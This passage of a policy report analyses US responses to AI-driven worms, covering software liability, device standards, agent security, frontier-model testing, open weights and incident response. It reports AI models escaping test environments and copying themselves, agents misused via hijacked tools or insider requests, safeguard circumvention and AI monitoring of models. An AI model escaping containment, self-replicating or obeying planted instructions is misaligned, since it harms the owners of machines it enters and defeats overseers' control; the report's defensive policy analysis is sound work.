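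Without such a division, private companies may apply the federal deadlines indiscriminately. Wiley warns that people may mistake the directive for a general standard. Rosanes (2026) reports in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* that the directive does not bind insurers but may become their benchmark. Insurance could spread good practice faster than regulation, but it could also leave a small firm without cover for missing a deadline written for federal agencies.

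Rules about specific technology also go out of date. CISA's catalogue avoids much of this problem because the duty in the directive stays the same while the list of flaws changes as attacks do. Congress could do the same for critical infrastructure by writing the lasting duties into law and letting an agency update the list of urgent flaws within stated limits. Inspectors should test results where they can, for example by trying to reach the control network from an office computer, which reveals more than reading a written policy of keeping the two separate.

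### Who pays when software is insecure?

Operators depend on the security of the products they buy, and one fix by a manufacturer can protect millions of machines. In May 2024 CISA launched a secure-by-design pledge, in which software companies promised to make measurable progress on seven goals within a year. The goals included wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords and a significant drop in at least one class of vulnerability. Sixty-eight companies signed at the launch, and many more followed. A pledge costs the government almost nothing and can help customers press vendors to improve. But CISA cannot penalise a company that falls short, and companies with no reputation to protect are the least likely to sign.

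The government has used its buying power inconsistently. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a requirement that software suppliers attest to secure development practices, so each agency now decides what to ask for. Suppliers can sign attestations without improving their practices, but dropping the common rule gives them a weaker and less predictable incentive to develop software securely.

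Liability would make software makers pay for some of the harm their insecure products cause. Software licences usually disclaim or cap the maker's responsibility, and people who never bought the product often struggle to recover purely financial losses. The Biden administration's 2023 strategy proposed a law that would stop makers with market power from fully disclaiming liability. The law would also protect makers from liability if they followed recognised practices, based partly on NIST's framework for secure software development. Congress has not passed such a law.

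American negligence law has a well-known test for how much care is reasonable, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose a $50,000 review with an AI model would find and fix a flaw that otherwise has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 million in damage. The expected loss is $100,000, so the maker should pay for the review. As AI makes flaws cheaper to find, makers have a weaker excuse for not looking for them.

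Opponents of liability have good arguments too. A criminal is the immediate cause of a worm's damage, and the victim may have ignored a patch for months. A court would have to divide the blame between the attacker, the victim, the vendor and perhaps dozens of people whose free code the vendor used. Large companies could afford the lawsuits more easily than new ones.

A narrow law would address much of this. It could cover commercial vendors that shipped a shared default password, ignored a credible report of a flaw a worm could use, or stopped issuing fixes before a promised date. Volunteers who publish code for free should be exempt. The safe harbour should require evidence of testing and prompt repair, and exclude vendors that knew about the flaw and did nothing. Otherwise vendors could get a product certified and then neglect it without being liable.

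The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to goods placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, property damage or lost personal data caused by a defect, including a missing security update. Businesses cannot use it to recover their own losses, so it would cover only part of the damage from a worm like NotPetya.

### Cheap devices that nobody maintains

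Television boxes are the hardest case for all of these policies. The buyer wants a low price and may never notice an infection, while the harm falls on whoever the attacker targets next. The maker may be an obscure foreign company that no longer exists by the time anyone sues. If secure settings and updates added $2 to the price of a $55 box, shoppers comparing it with an insecure one would see only the price difference. Yet securing as many boxes as Kimwolf infected at its peak would cost about $4 million, and a single large attack on other networks could easily cause more damage than that.

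The United States has opted for a label, the US Cyber Trust Mark, which the FCC approved in 2024 for wireless consumer products that meet security criteria based on NIST's work. Shoppers can scan a code on the label for details such as how long the product will receive updates. The White House launched the scheme in January 2025. That June, the FCC's new chairman began investigating the Chinese ties of UL Solutions, the company chosen to run it, and UL Solutions withdrew in December. An executive order from June 2025 had set January 2027 as the target for requiring the label on consumer devices sold to the federal government, but the company's withdrawal put that timetable in doubt.

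Even a working label would do little about the least secure devices, because labelling is voluntary and the makers of those devices would not apply. Other jurisdictions have set mandatory minimum standards.

| | US Cyber Trust Mark | California, since 2020 | United Kingdom, since April 2024 | European Union, mainly from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared default passwords | Barred for the label | Effectively banned | Banned | Secure settings required by default |
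| Security updates | Support period shown | No specific duty | Maker must state how long they last | Normally at least five years |
| Duties on importers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine | Loss of the label | No set amount | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

The British law is short and cheap to follow, but it lets a maker promise only a few months of updates as long as it states the period. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires much more. Since September 2026, makers have also had to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Small makers will find the Act's required documentation costly, and some may raise prices or leave the market.

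The United States could adopt Britain's ban on universal default passwords, set a minimum support period and require makers to close remote-control access that owners don't need, such as the access Kimwolf's operators used. When the maker has no American presence, importers and online marketplaces should be responsible for the product, since they are the only parties a regulator can reach. The FCC already approves wireless devices before sale and would be a natural enforcer, though Congress should clearly define the agency's authority.

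Such a law would work slowly. If households replaced a random fifth of their boxes each year, and every new one was secure, it would take about nine years to protect the 87 per cent needed to stop the illustrative worm by that means alone. The delay is a reason to start soon. Sales rules also cannot secure the boxes already in people's homes, so internet providers or an organised clean-up would have to deal with those.

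### Organisations that use AI agents

A company can install a secure operating system and then give an AI agent access to everything on it. The main federal advice on this danger is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and the NSA. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access.

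One of its examples is an agent that installs patches and has permission to change files across a company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it. In another example, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and gains the agent's power to approve payments. The audit records look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step.

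The guide's main defences would also hinder instructions that spread between agents:

- Each agent has its own cryptographic identity, and systems refuse any agent missing from a trusted register.
- Agents have the least access they need and cannot increase it themselves.
- Separate agents handle separate jobs, with barriers between them.
- A person approves high-stakes actions.
- Agents cannot alter the logs, and staff can return them to an earlier safe state.

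Verifying an agent's identity would not by itself stop a trusted agent from passing on an attacker's text, since the message does come from that agent. Barriers and limited permissions are more useful against this problem. Filters for malicious instructions may catch some attacks, but a model cannot reliably separate instructions from the material it is reading. Tracking untrusted text, as Zha and Wang propose, would be a useful addition.

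None of this advice binds private companies, and the technical standards are unfinished. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to NIST from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that the main federal security standards assume software that only follows fixed instructions. NIST was still developing controls for AI agents early in the year, although agencies were already using the agents. The comment also cites a February scan of an online marketplace for agent add-ons that found 824 malicious or unauthorised ones among about 10,700. At that rate, an organisation that installed ten at random would more likely than not install at least one of them.

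In October, NIST followed with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out principles for identifying agents. It is also taking comments until 18 December on a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them (NIST, 2026). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is meant mainly for AI laboratories ("super intelligence" is the government's current term for advanced AI), but its voluntary advice on monitoring agents, shutting them down and keeping evidence may also apply to organisations that deploy agents.

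FDD wants federal contracts to require compliance with updated standards, including a rule that an agent gets only as much autonomy as its task needs. R Street Institute's *The Rise of AI Agents* recommends voluntary guidelines for each sector instead, so that rules can keep up with the technology and leave room for agents that help defenders. Caution about detailed mandates is reasonable while NIST is still defining the terms, but some duties should apply whichever model an agent uses, because an organization that cannot meet them has given the agent too much access. Federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators should have to keep a list of their agents, name a person responsible for each, and be able to cut off any agent's access within minutes. They should also have to show that an agent reading outside messages cannot change safety-critical controls without a person's approval.

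## Should the law restrict AI developers, open models or computing power?

Rules for owners and manufacturers take effect one machine at a time, but Congress could also act earlier by regulating the companies that train AI models, publish them or rent out the chips that run them. The case for new law is strongest for testing and laboratory security at frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Delaying some open-weight releases could give defenders time, but no law can recall a model that criminals have already downloaded. Identity checks on cloud customers would hardly affect a worm that runs on hijacked computers.

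The options also differ in whether they restrain people who misuse a model or models that act on their own.

| Option | Misuse by people | Models acting on their own | AI worm using a model its author already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Shows which models need restrictions | Can reveal break-outs and self-copying | No effect |
| Refusals and vetted access | Main purpose | Little effect | No effect |
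| Laboratory security | Makes parameters harder to steal | Main way to contain them | No effect |
| Delayed open release | Gives defenders time to patch | Little effect | Leaves it fewer flaws to exploit |
| Cloud customer checks | Help to trace attackers who rent chips | Could stop a model from renting computers | Almost no effect |

### Testing models before release

To test a model for worm-related ability, testers would put it in a sealed network with a good harness and see whether it can get into another machine, start a working copy of itself there and have that copy do the same. They would also test a version without refusals, because a thief or a determined user might end up with one.

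California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them, as Halstead and Righetti note. Neither law sets a standard test of whether a model can spread itself. The federal test under the June 2026 order is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the framework for that test by 10 September.

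Tests can miss a dangerous ability if they are too short. If a model succeeds in a share p of attempts, the chance that testers see at least one success in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the Palisade experiments, GPT-5 failed in all 47 runs that it did not refuse. A model with a true success rate of 6 per cent would fail 47 times in a row about one time in 18. Even a rate of 2 per cent could sustain a worm if each copy made more than 50 attempts before removal. To be 95 per cent sure that a model's rate was below 2 per cent, testers would need 149 failures in a row. A law that required testing but set no minimum number of runs could let a developer stop after ten.

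The usual objection to longer government testing is that it would delay releases. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says the rejected May draft of the order allowed the government 90 days with a model instead of 30. PBS reported that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for a fast-moving industry. President Trump cancelled the signing of the earlier version, saying he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China. But the delay can be limited, because 149 runs can take place side by side and testers can start before a developer has finished preparing its product. A deadline for the government's answer would protect developers better than a window too short for a proper test.

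A second dispute concerns who should judge the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, assess the models while federal agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The extra step would take time, but it would give companies and the public more reason to trust a secret test.

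#### How voluntary is the present system?

The government has already taken two models off the market without a licensing law. In June 2026, within days of Anthropic releasing Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic complied by taking both models offline (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*), which cut off American users too. Commerce lifted the limits on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

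The episode shows that officials can quickly withdraw a hosted model when its developer is American. It also shows that export law is a crude tool for doing so. The June order, signed only days before, had ruled out using its own provisions to require approval, but the government could still stop a release under export law. A developer could not have known beforehand which test it had to pass.

Congress is considering more formal powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have advanced models evaluated and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what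 the administration already does. They report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would override them, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

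A power to block releases is easier to defend if the law specifies what triggers it. For worms, the trigger could be a model that repeatedly completes the whole infection cycle against ordinary, patched machines, or one that writes working exploits for software on millions of computers. The regulator should have to decide by a fixed date and give the developer its reasons, in confidence if necessary. Licensing every advanced model would catch more dangerous ones, but it would also delay models with no unusual hacking ability while a small office reviewed them all.

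### Safeguards and vetted access

Once testing shows that a model is dangerous, its developer can limit what the public may do with it by training it to refuse requests for exploits, adding filters to catch attempts to get around those refusals, and watching accounts for suspicious patterns. Customers who do legitimate security work can apply for a version with fewer limits.

Anthropic used this approach for the earlier Mythos model, which it previewed in April 2026. Halstead and Righetti report that it first gave roughly 150 vetted organisations access through Project Glasswing. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders had good reason to want those abilities before attackers got them. Anthropic later released Fable, a version with strong safeguards, to the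 public.

Safeguards work best against less skilled attackers. Respondents to the GovAI survey generally expected refusals to affect hobbyists and individual hackers, while more sophisticated groups would find ways around them. In the GovAI damage model, AI adds risk largely by giving individual hackers skills they now lack. A safeguard that stopped only those hackers would therefore address much of the added danger, as long as they could not download an equally capable model.

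Security testers and criminals often ask for the same thing, as the ARTEX cases showed. A developer that refuses every such request drives honest testers to less careful suppliers, but taking every user at their word provides no safeguard. Developers can avoid both problems by vetting customers, and can also ask for proof that the target's owner has agreed to the test.

This approach hurts defenders who are not on the list. A programme with 150 members cannot include every water utility or volunteer software project. The June order has a similar problem because it sets no public criteria for choosing its "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Such criteria could admit a supplier that patches systems for a hundred small utilities, even if none of those utilities could pass a security review.

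Vetted accounts would also attract thieves. An AI worm that collected access keys could use a trusted customer's account to get help that is blocked in the public version. Developers should make stolen passwords much less useful by tying the less restricted version to approved machines and physical login keys, and by capping how much any one account can do in an hour.

None of this would have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026, because the testers were authorised users making legitimate requests and the models reached the wrong machines.

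### Secure laboratories

Laboratories have to secure their models against both theft and escape. If someone steals a model's parameters, the developer's refusals and account bans no longer apply to the stolen copy. Several respondents to the GovAI survey worried that sophisticated attackers would steal a model, remove its safety measures and sell exploits as a service. The survey's scenario for a hosted model assumed security good enough to stop a moderate effort by an individual hacker. A well-funded state or an experienced gang would still be a serious threat to a model with that level of security.

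The Future of Life Institute's *Cybersecurity and AI* (2023) compared frontier developers to high-risk biological laboratories and called for minimum standards for security staffing, simulated attacks and outside evaluation. Staff numbers are a poor measure, since a company can employ many people and still have weak security. Limits on outgoing data are easier to check. If a model's parameters take up one terabyte and the machines holding them can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a hacker, or the model itself, would need 100 days to copy it over the network. An insider with a hard drive could still get around the limit, so developers would also need to control physical access.

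#### The October 2026 guidance

Containment failed often enough in 2026 for the government to publish its own advice. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI's models had also escaped from a test environment, and that many researchers at the leading companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer. The true number is unknown, partly because monitoring was weak.

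In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued one jointly written document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, though news coverage could give the impression that there were two. Johnson presented it as guidance on securing test environments, while Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, presented it as advice on handling incidents. Johnson's quotations match the document's wording, and Townsend's summary matches its structure. NIST was represented by its AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

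The document sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Several items in the first stage directly concern self-spreading code.

| Advice to developers | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Allow network access only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway | Keeps an agent away from outside machines, whatever it believes about the test |
| Look for channels through which a model could copy its parameters or run unmonitored | Makes self-copying harder |
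| Use temporary machines and limit messages between agents | Leaves fewer places for copies or hidden notes to survive |
| Expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up | Gives testers a reason to check the walls first |
| Build a fast way to stop an agent | Limits the damage when the other measures fail |

The advice on network access applies directly to the Claude incidents. A gateway that blocked every unapproved address would have contained the models despite the configuration mistake, whether or not they believed the targets were real.

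The agencies define a "control incident" as significant actions that break the operator's rules and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. This mostly excludes cases where an agent follows malicious text planted by an outsider. The definition reasonably separates misbehaving models from hijacked ones, but instructions passed between agents can do the same damage as a misbehaving model, so a test environment needs to contain both.

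In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies advise developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, but a company whose systems a model has entered cannot require developers to do any of this. A duty to report incidents would help with notification, and compulsory containment would reduce the number of victims.

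The agencies recommend independent auditors, and Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. The criticism is reasonable for containment, since checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is ordinary network security. Judging why a model tried to get out takes different expertise, which the research groups are more likely to have. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because people cannot read so much data. That makes a hard limit on network access more important, because it works even if the AI monitor misses something.

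#### What should be compulsory?

A short law could require frontier developers, and contractors they hire to test their models' hacking ability, to meet three conditions. No agent under test may reach an outside system that the testers have not approved. An independent team must try to break the containment before the test begins. Staff must be able to stop every agent within a stated time. These conditions describe results, so developers could change their methods without waiting for Congress to amend the law. The agencies expect new technical solutions to change the details.

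A sealed network makes a few tests less realistic, such as those of how a model searches the live web, and some developers will object to it for that reason. Tests of break-ins need realistic targets, but developers can build these inside the sealed network. In Toronto, Guan and colleagues ran their worm on an isolated virtual network, kept the controls outside the machines it could infect, and gave the worm built-in limits on its spread. They also restricted access to the code and plan to publish the test environment for others to use. If a university group can do this, it is reasonable to ask the same of the largest AI companies.

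### Open-weight models

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, as happened in June, but not an open-weight one. Guan and colleagues call central controls such as refusals and usage limits "structurally irrelevant" to their worm, because it ran an open-weight model on machines it had infected. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals. The law can act on such a model only before its release.

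There are alternatives to a complete ban. A developer could delay publication until vendors have patched the flaws the model can find. It could release the model in stages, offering it as a hosted service first and publishing the parameters only if no serious misuse appears. It could also give selected defenders the full model before everyone else.

#### The GovAI survey on release policies

Halstead and Righetti asked respondents in their first survey wave to compare three policies, assuming the jump in hackers' abilities from the GovAI report's main scenario.

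| Policy | Who gets what |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted open release | Anyone can download the model, which does not refuse harmful requests |
| Hosted model with safeguards | Customers use it through the developer's servers, with refusals and measures against getting around them |
| Four-month head start | The public gets the safeguarded version while selected defenders get full abilities; after four months anyone can download the unrestricted model |

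The defenders in the third policy were Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of researchers paid to find flaws. Compared with unrestricted release, the median expert and the median superforecaster thought both alternatives would reduce the risk of a worm costing more than $10 billion. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect.

Many doubted that four months would be enough, because defenders would have to deal with so many flaws at once. Some argued that the later open release would cancel out much of the benefit. The survey was too small to be conclusive, and it predates Mythos.

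Whether a head start would work depends on how quickly vendors write patches and owners install them. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that owners of widely used software install 90 per cent of patches within two weeks to three months of the patches' release. If installation takes three months, a four-month head start leaves one month to find a flaw and write the patch. If the vendor took the customary 90 days to write it, installation would finish about two months too late, even if a defender found the flaw on the first day. If patches took two weeks to write and another two to install, defenders could deal with several rounds of flaws in the four months.

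Machines still unpatched after the head start would be in more danger than before. In one Anthropic test, Mythos produced demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 flaws in the core of Windows, the first 31 minutes after the patch became available. A head start therefore helps much more when someone is also responsible for getting the patches installed. It would do little for television boxes whose makers never issue patches.

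#### The case for open models

Open models also help defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending details of its network to an outside company. An organisation that doesn't qualify for vetted access can still use one to search its software for flaws. A downloaded model also keeps working when the government or the developer withdraws a hosted one, an assurance that defenders who depended on Fable in June 2026 did not have.

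Researchers need access to the models that attackers will use. The Toronto and Palisade teams could show what a self-sustaining worm can do only because they had open-weight models to run. Future work on detecting such worms will depend on the same access. Open weights also let outsiders repeat a test without the developer's permission.

The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, weighed such benefits in 2024 and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. The worm experiments of 2026 are the kind of evidence it was waiting for, but they do not support restricting every open model, because attackers gain little from a new model that is no better at breaking into computers than one they can already download.

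A sensible rule would compare each new model with the best open-weight model already available, using the same harness and targets. In the Palisade tests, the best open-weight model scored 33 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81 per cent. Publishing the parameters of a model that scored 35 per cent would change little, but a four-month delay would make sense for one that scored 81 per cent, because its publication could change a great deal.

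The rule should depend on ability because size is a poor guide. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of training effort is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In the Palisade tests, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself across three rented machines in other countries. Alibaba said that it trained its earlier Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. If it used as many for this model, training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventeenth of the state threshold. A quick screening test for smaller models would catch such cases, and most developers would never need to do more.

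#### Chinese models and the reach of American law

Even a well-designed American delay would not cover the models that appear most often in this evidence, because they come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

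Those bans could protect the government from a supplier it does not trust, but they would do little about worms, because criminals could still use the banned models. Better American open models could win customers from Chinese rivals, but attackers could download them too. If Congress funds such models, it should make the money conditional on the same testing and, where necessary, the same delay.

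Congress can set conditions for federal buyers and contractors, and the Commerce Department can restrict business with foreign technology suppliers on national security grounds, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. Congress could also require American hosting sites to stop distributing a particular model, but people could still get it from a foreign site or from one another. The United States cannot compel a laboratory in China to delay publication, and American export rules generally do not cover information that is already public.

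A delay for American developers might also face a constitutional challenge. Federal appeals courts have treated source code as speech protected by the First Amendment, but courts have not settled whether that protection extends to a model's parameters. A short delay based on a measured danger would be easier to defend than a general ban.

The strongest objection to acting alone is that American developers would lose users to Chinese ones and attackers would be no worse off. This objection is strongest when an equally capable foreign model is already available, but in that case the comparison rule would impose no delay. When an American model is clearly ahead, the delay could give defenders months they would not otherwise have. An agreement with China on testing the most dangerous models would help more, but the United States does not need to wait for one before testing its own.

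### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud companies rent out the powerful chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Under a customer check, sometimes called "know your customer" after the rules for banks, a provider confirms who is renting the chips before supplying them. The provider might also have to report customers who train very large models. The Future of Life Institute recommended both measures in 2023, along with registering large training runs.

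The legal basis for monitoring foreign cloud customers has changed with each administration. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for checking their identity. President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), also called for reports on foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed rules under both orders in January 2024, but had not made them final when President Trump returned to office a year later and revoked the 2023 order. His 2021 order was a separate basis for identity checks, but as of December 2026 American cloud providers still appear to have no general federal duty to make them. Sanctions law does forbid dealings with certain people and companies.

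Such checks could help investigators, because an attacker who rents chips to adapt a model or rehearse an attack would leave a name, or at least a false name and a payment to trace. But preparing an AI worm does not take much computing power. The Toronto worm's model needed a single graphics processor, which would rent for about $500 a week at an assumed price of $3 an hour. A student or a small business might run up the same bill. A rule aimed at large training runs would miss such a rental, and a rule covering every customer would require providers to collect identity documents from huge numbers of people to find very few attackers.

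An AI worm that runs on infected machines uses its victims' computing power, so its author pays nothing for computing as it spreads. If it infects a cloud customer's machine, the provider's records will show a real company that passed every check. The attacker could also use a foreign provider or a home computer with a good graphics card.

Cloud providers can do more by looking for signs that a customer's machine has been hijacked. If a rented computer that normally serves a shop's website suddenly starts running a language model, the provider should warn the customer. Providers can often notice a jump in chip use or network traffic without reading the customer's files. They should not shut the machine down on that evidence alone, because the shop may have added a chatbot.

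Identity checks might be more useful against an AI system that copied itself on its own initiative. Such a system would need somewhere to run, and renting a computer is easier than breaking into one if nobody asks who is paying. Requiring each account to belong to a verified person or company would prevent the system from renting anonymously, but it would not stop a system that stole a customer's login or could break into machines.

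## What can government do once a worm is spreading?

The federal government has a plan for coordinating its own agencies if a worm gets past all these controls. With a judge's approval, it can also delete malware from private machines, but it can order very few private owners to act. Its procedures suit attacks that unfold over weeks, so a fast worm would spread before most of them took effect.

### Noticing the outbreak

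CISA has sensors on civilian federal networks. Elsewhere it depends on reports from victims, security companies and researchers.

Researchers also watch network telescopes, large blocks of internet addresses that no real machine uses. A worm that picks addresses at random soon contacts one of them. If a telescope covers one address in 256, the chance that it sees at least one of n random attempts is:

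1 − (255/256)ⁿ

That comes to 98 per cent after 1,000 attempts, which a machine infected with Slammer typically made in less than a second. An AI worm might hardly show up, because it makes far fewer attempts and can choose targets from what it finds on infected machines. Decoys inside real networks are better for detecting it. Nobody has a good reason to log in to a fake printer in a hospital, so staff can treat any attempt as suspicious. CISA could supply hospitals and utilities that have no night staff with decoys and someone to watch them.

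Officials then have to decide whether the event is serious enough to trigger a national response. SecurityWeek reports that the government's draft response plan has a detection phase for deciding whether an attack is a "significant cyber incident" and a response phase for containing it, removing it and recovering. The 2016 presidential directive on cyberattacks reserves that label for incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to such things as national security, the economy or public safety. The word "likely" gives officials some room to include cases that might seem to fall short, such as a million infected television boxes that had not yet attacked anyone. Officials should use that room for any self-copying code whose copies double in number every few days or faster.

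### A response plan from 2016

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan dates from 2016, two years before Congress created CISA in its present form. CISA says its update to the plan covers four lines of effort, including asset response (helping victims) and threat response (investigating and disrupting the attacker). The FBI's 2026 cyber strategy confirms that the bureau leads threat response. For a significant incident, the agencies form a joint coordination group, which gives them no new powers over private networks.

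Federal agencies can take days to form a group to coordinate their response. In December 2020, after Russian hackers entered government networks through software from the company SolarWinds, the agencies announced such a group three days after CISA issued its emergency directive. A worm as fast as WannaCry could have finished spreading by then.

The update to the National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP) is badly overdue. CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) scheduled it for the end of 2024, but that December CISA released only a draft, *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), which states that it does not represent the government's final position. Public comment closed on 14 February 2025, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, and CISA does not appear to have published a final version since. Finishing the update would help, but the draft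 leaves more specific problems to later planning documents. A short annex on self-spreading code could come first, listing who can authorise which actions at night, which cloud and AI companies to call, and which court papers lawyers can draft in advance.

In an internal memo of 2 November, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told senior leaders to concentrate on risky dependencies between infrastructure sectors, on disrupting major threats and on weaknesses that many systems share (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). The guidance also sets out what officials need to know about national preparedness and CISA's own ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). Knowing which supplier connects a hospital to a bank would help staff guess where a worm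 will go next. But the memo contains only priorities and questions, and CISA's reduced staff would have to answer those questions before an outbreak.

Plans also have flaws that nobody notices on paper. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to expose their blind spots. A good worm exercise would begin at 2 a.m. with email down, and the organisers would time how long it took to isolate the first machine.

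### Warning people in time

In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quoted an industry source who said cuts at CISA had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The FBI's new campaign, Countershift, partly addresses this. It runs from 30 November to 1 March in all 55 field offices, with help from CISA and the NSA, and is open to anyone from a large bank to a county government. Caputo's *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that most businesses first deal with their local FBI office after an attack, and Countershift tries to introduce them earlier.

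The FBI's Countershift campaign has six themes. Four are about prevention: protecting the passwords and keys that software uses, checking updates for hidden malicious code, securing AI systems, and verifying the identity of job applicants and vendors. The other two matter most during an outbreak. "Defend at machine speed" means deciding beforehand which protections take effect automatically and who can approve a step that might interrupt an essential service, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*. "Operate through disruption" means having a way to keep working while computers are down.

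The FBI justifies moving quickly by citing the ARTEX intrusions that took under three hours. Otto (2026), in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*, notes that the announcement did not say how common such fast intrusions were.

Security specialists interviewed in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) mostly welcomed the campaign, but several wanted more than advice. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos thought the government was late. He said that if the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, a fourth should hear about it in time to act. He also described the person at a small water utility who gets the alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without stopping the water. Thomas and Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens want the federal government to fund regional responders and round-the-clock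 monitoring that small operators can share. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was content for the government to issue warnings, like a weather station.

A public warning service is enough for a company with staff on duty, but a utility without them needs someone to call, which a 90-day campaign cannot provide. Shared monitoring is the better use of federal money because it would also catch ordinary attacks, which are far more common than worms.

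Warnings also have to go out over a channel the worm has not disrupted. In 1988 many sites missed news of the fixes because they had disconnected from the network that carried it. CISA, the FBI and foreign agencies published advice in September on how service providers should communicate during outages (Edwards 2026, *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications*). CISA should keep current phone numbers for the few hundred companies whose help it would need first, and call regularly to check that the numbers still work.

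### Cutting off infected homes

Internet providers could do more than any agency to slow a worm on home devices, because they can block its traffic without finding the owner or touching the device. One method is a walled garden, in which an infected household can reach only a page explaining the problem and a few essential services. Çetin and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a Dutch provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, malware that spreads by trying factory-set passwords. Within 14 days, 92 per cent of the isolated customers had removed the malware, while customers who were only emailed a warning were no more likely to remove it than those who were told nothing.

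The 92 per cent figure overstates how well the method works, since 58 to 74 per cent of infections also disappeared in networks where nobody warned the customers. Restarting a device erased Mirai, and a worm that survived a restart would be harder to remove. Still, isolation stops a device from infecting others even if its owner never cleans it.

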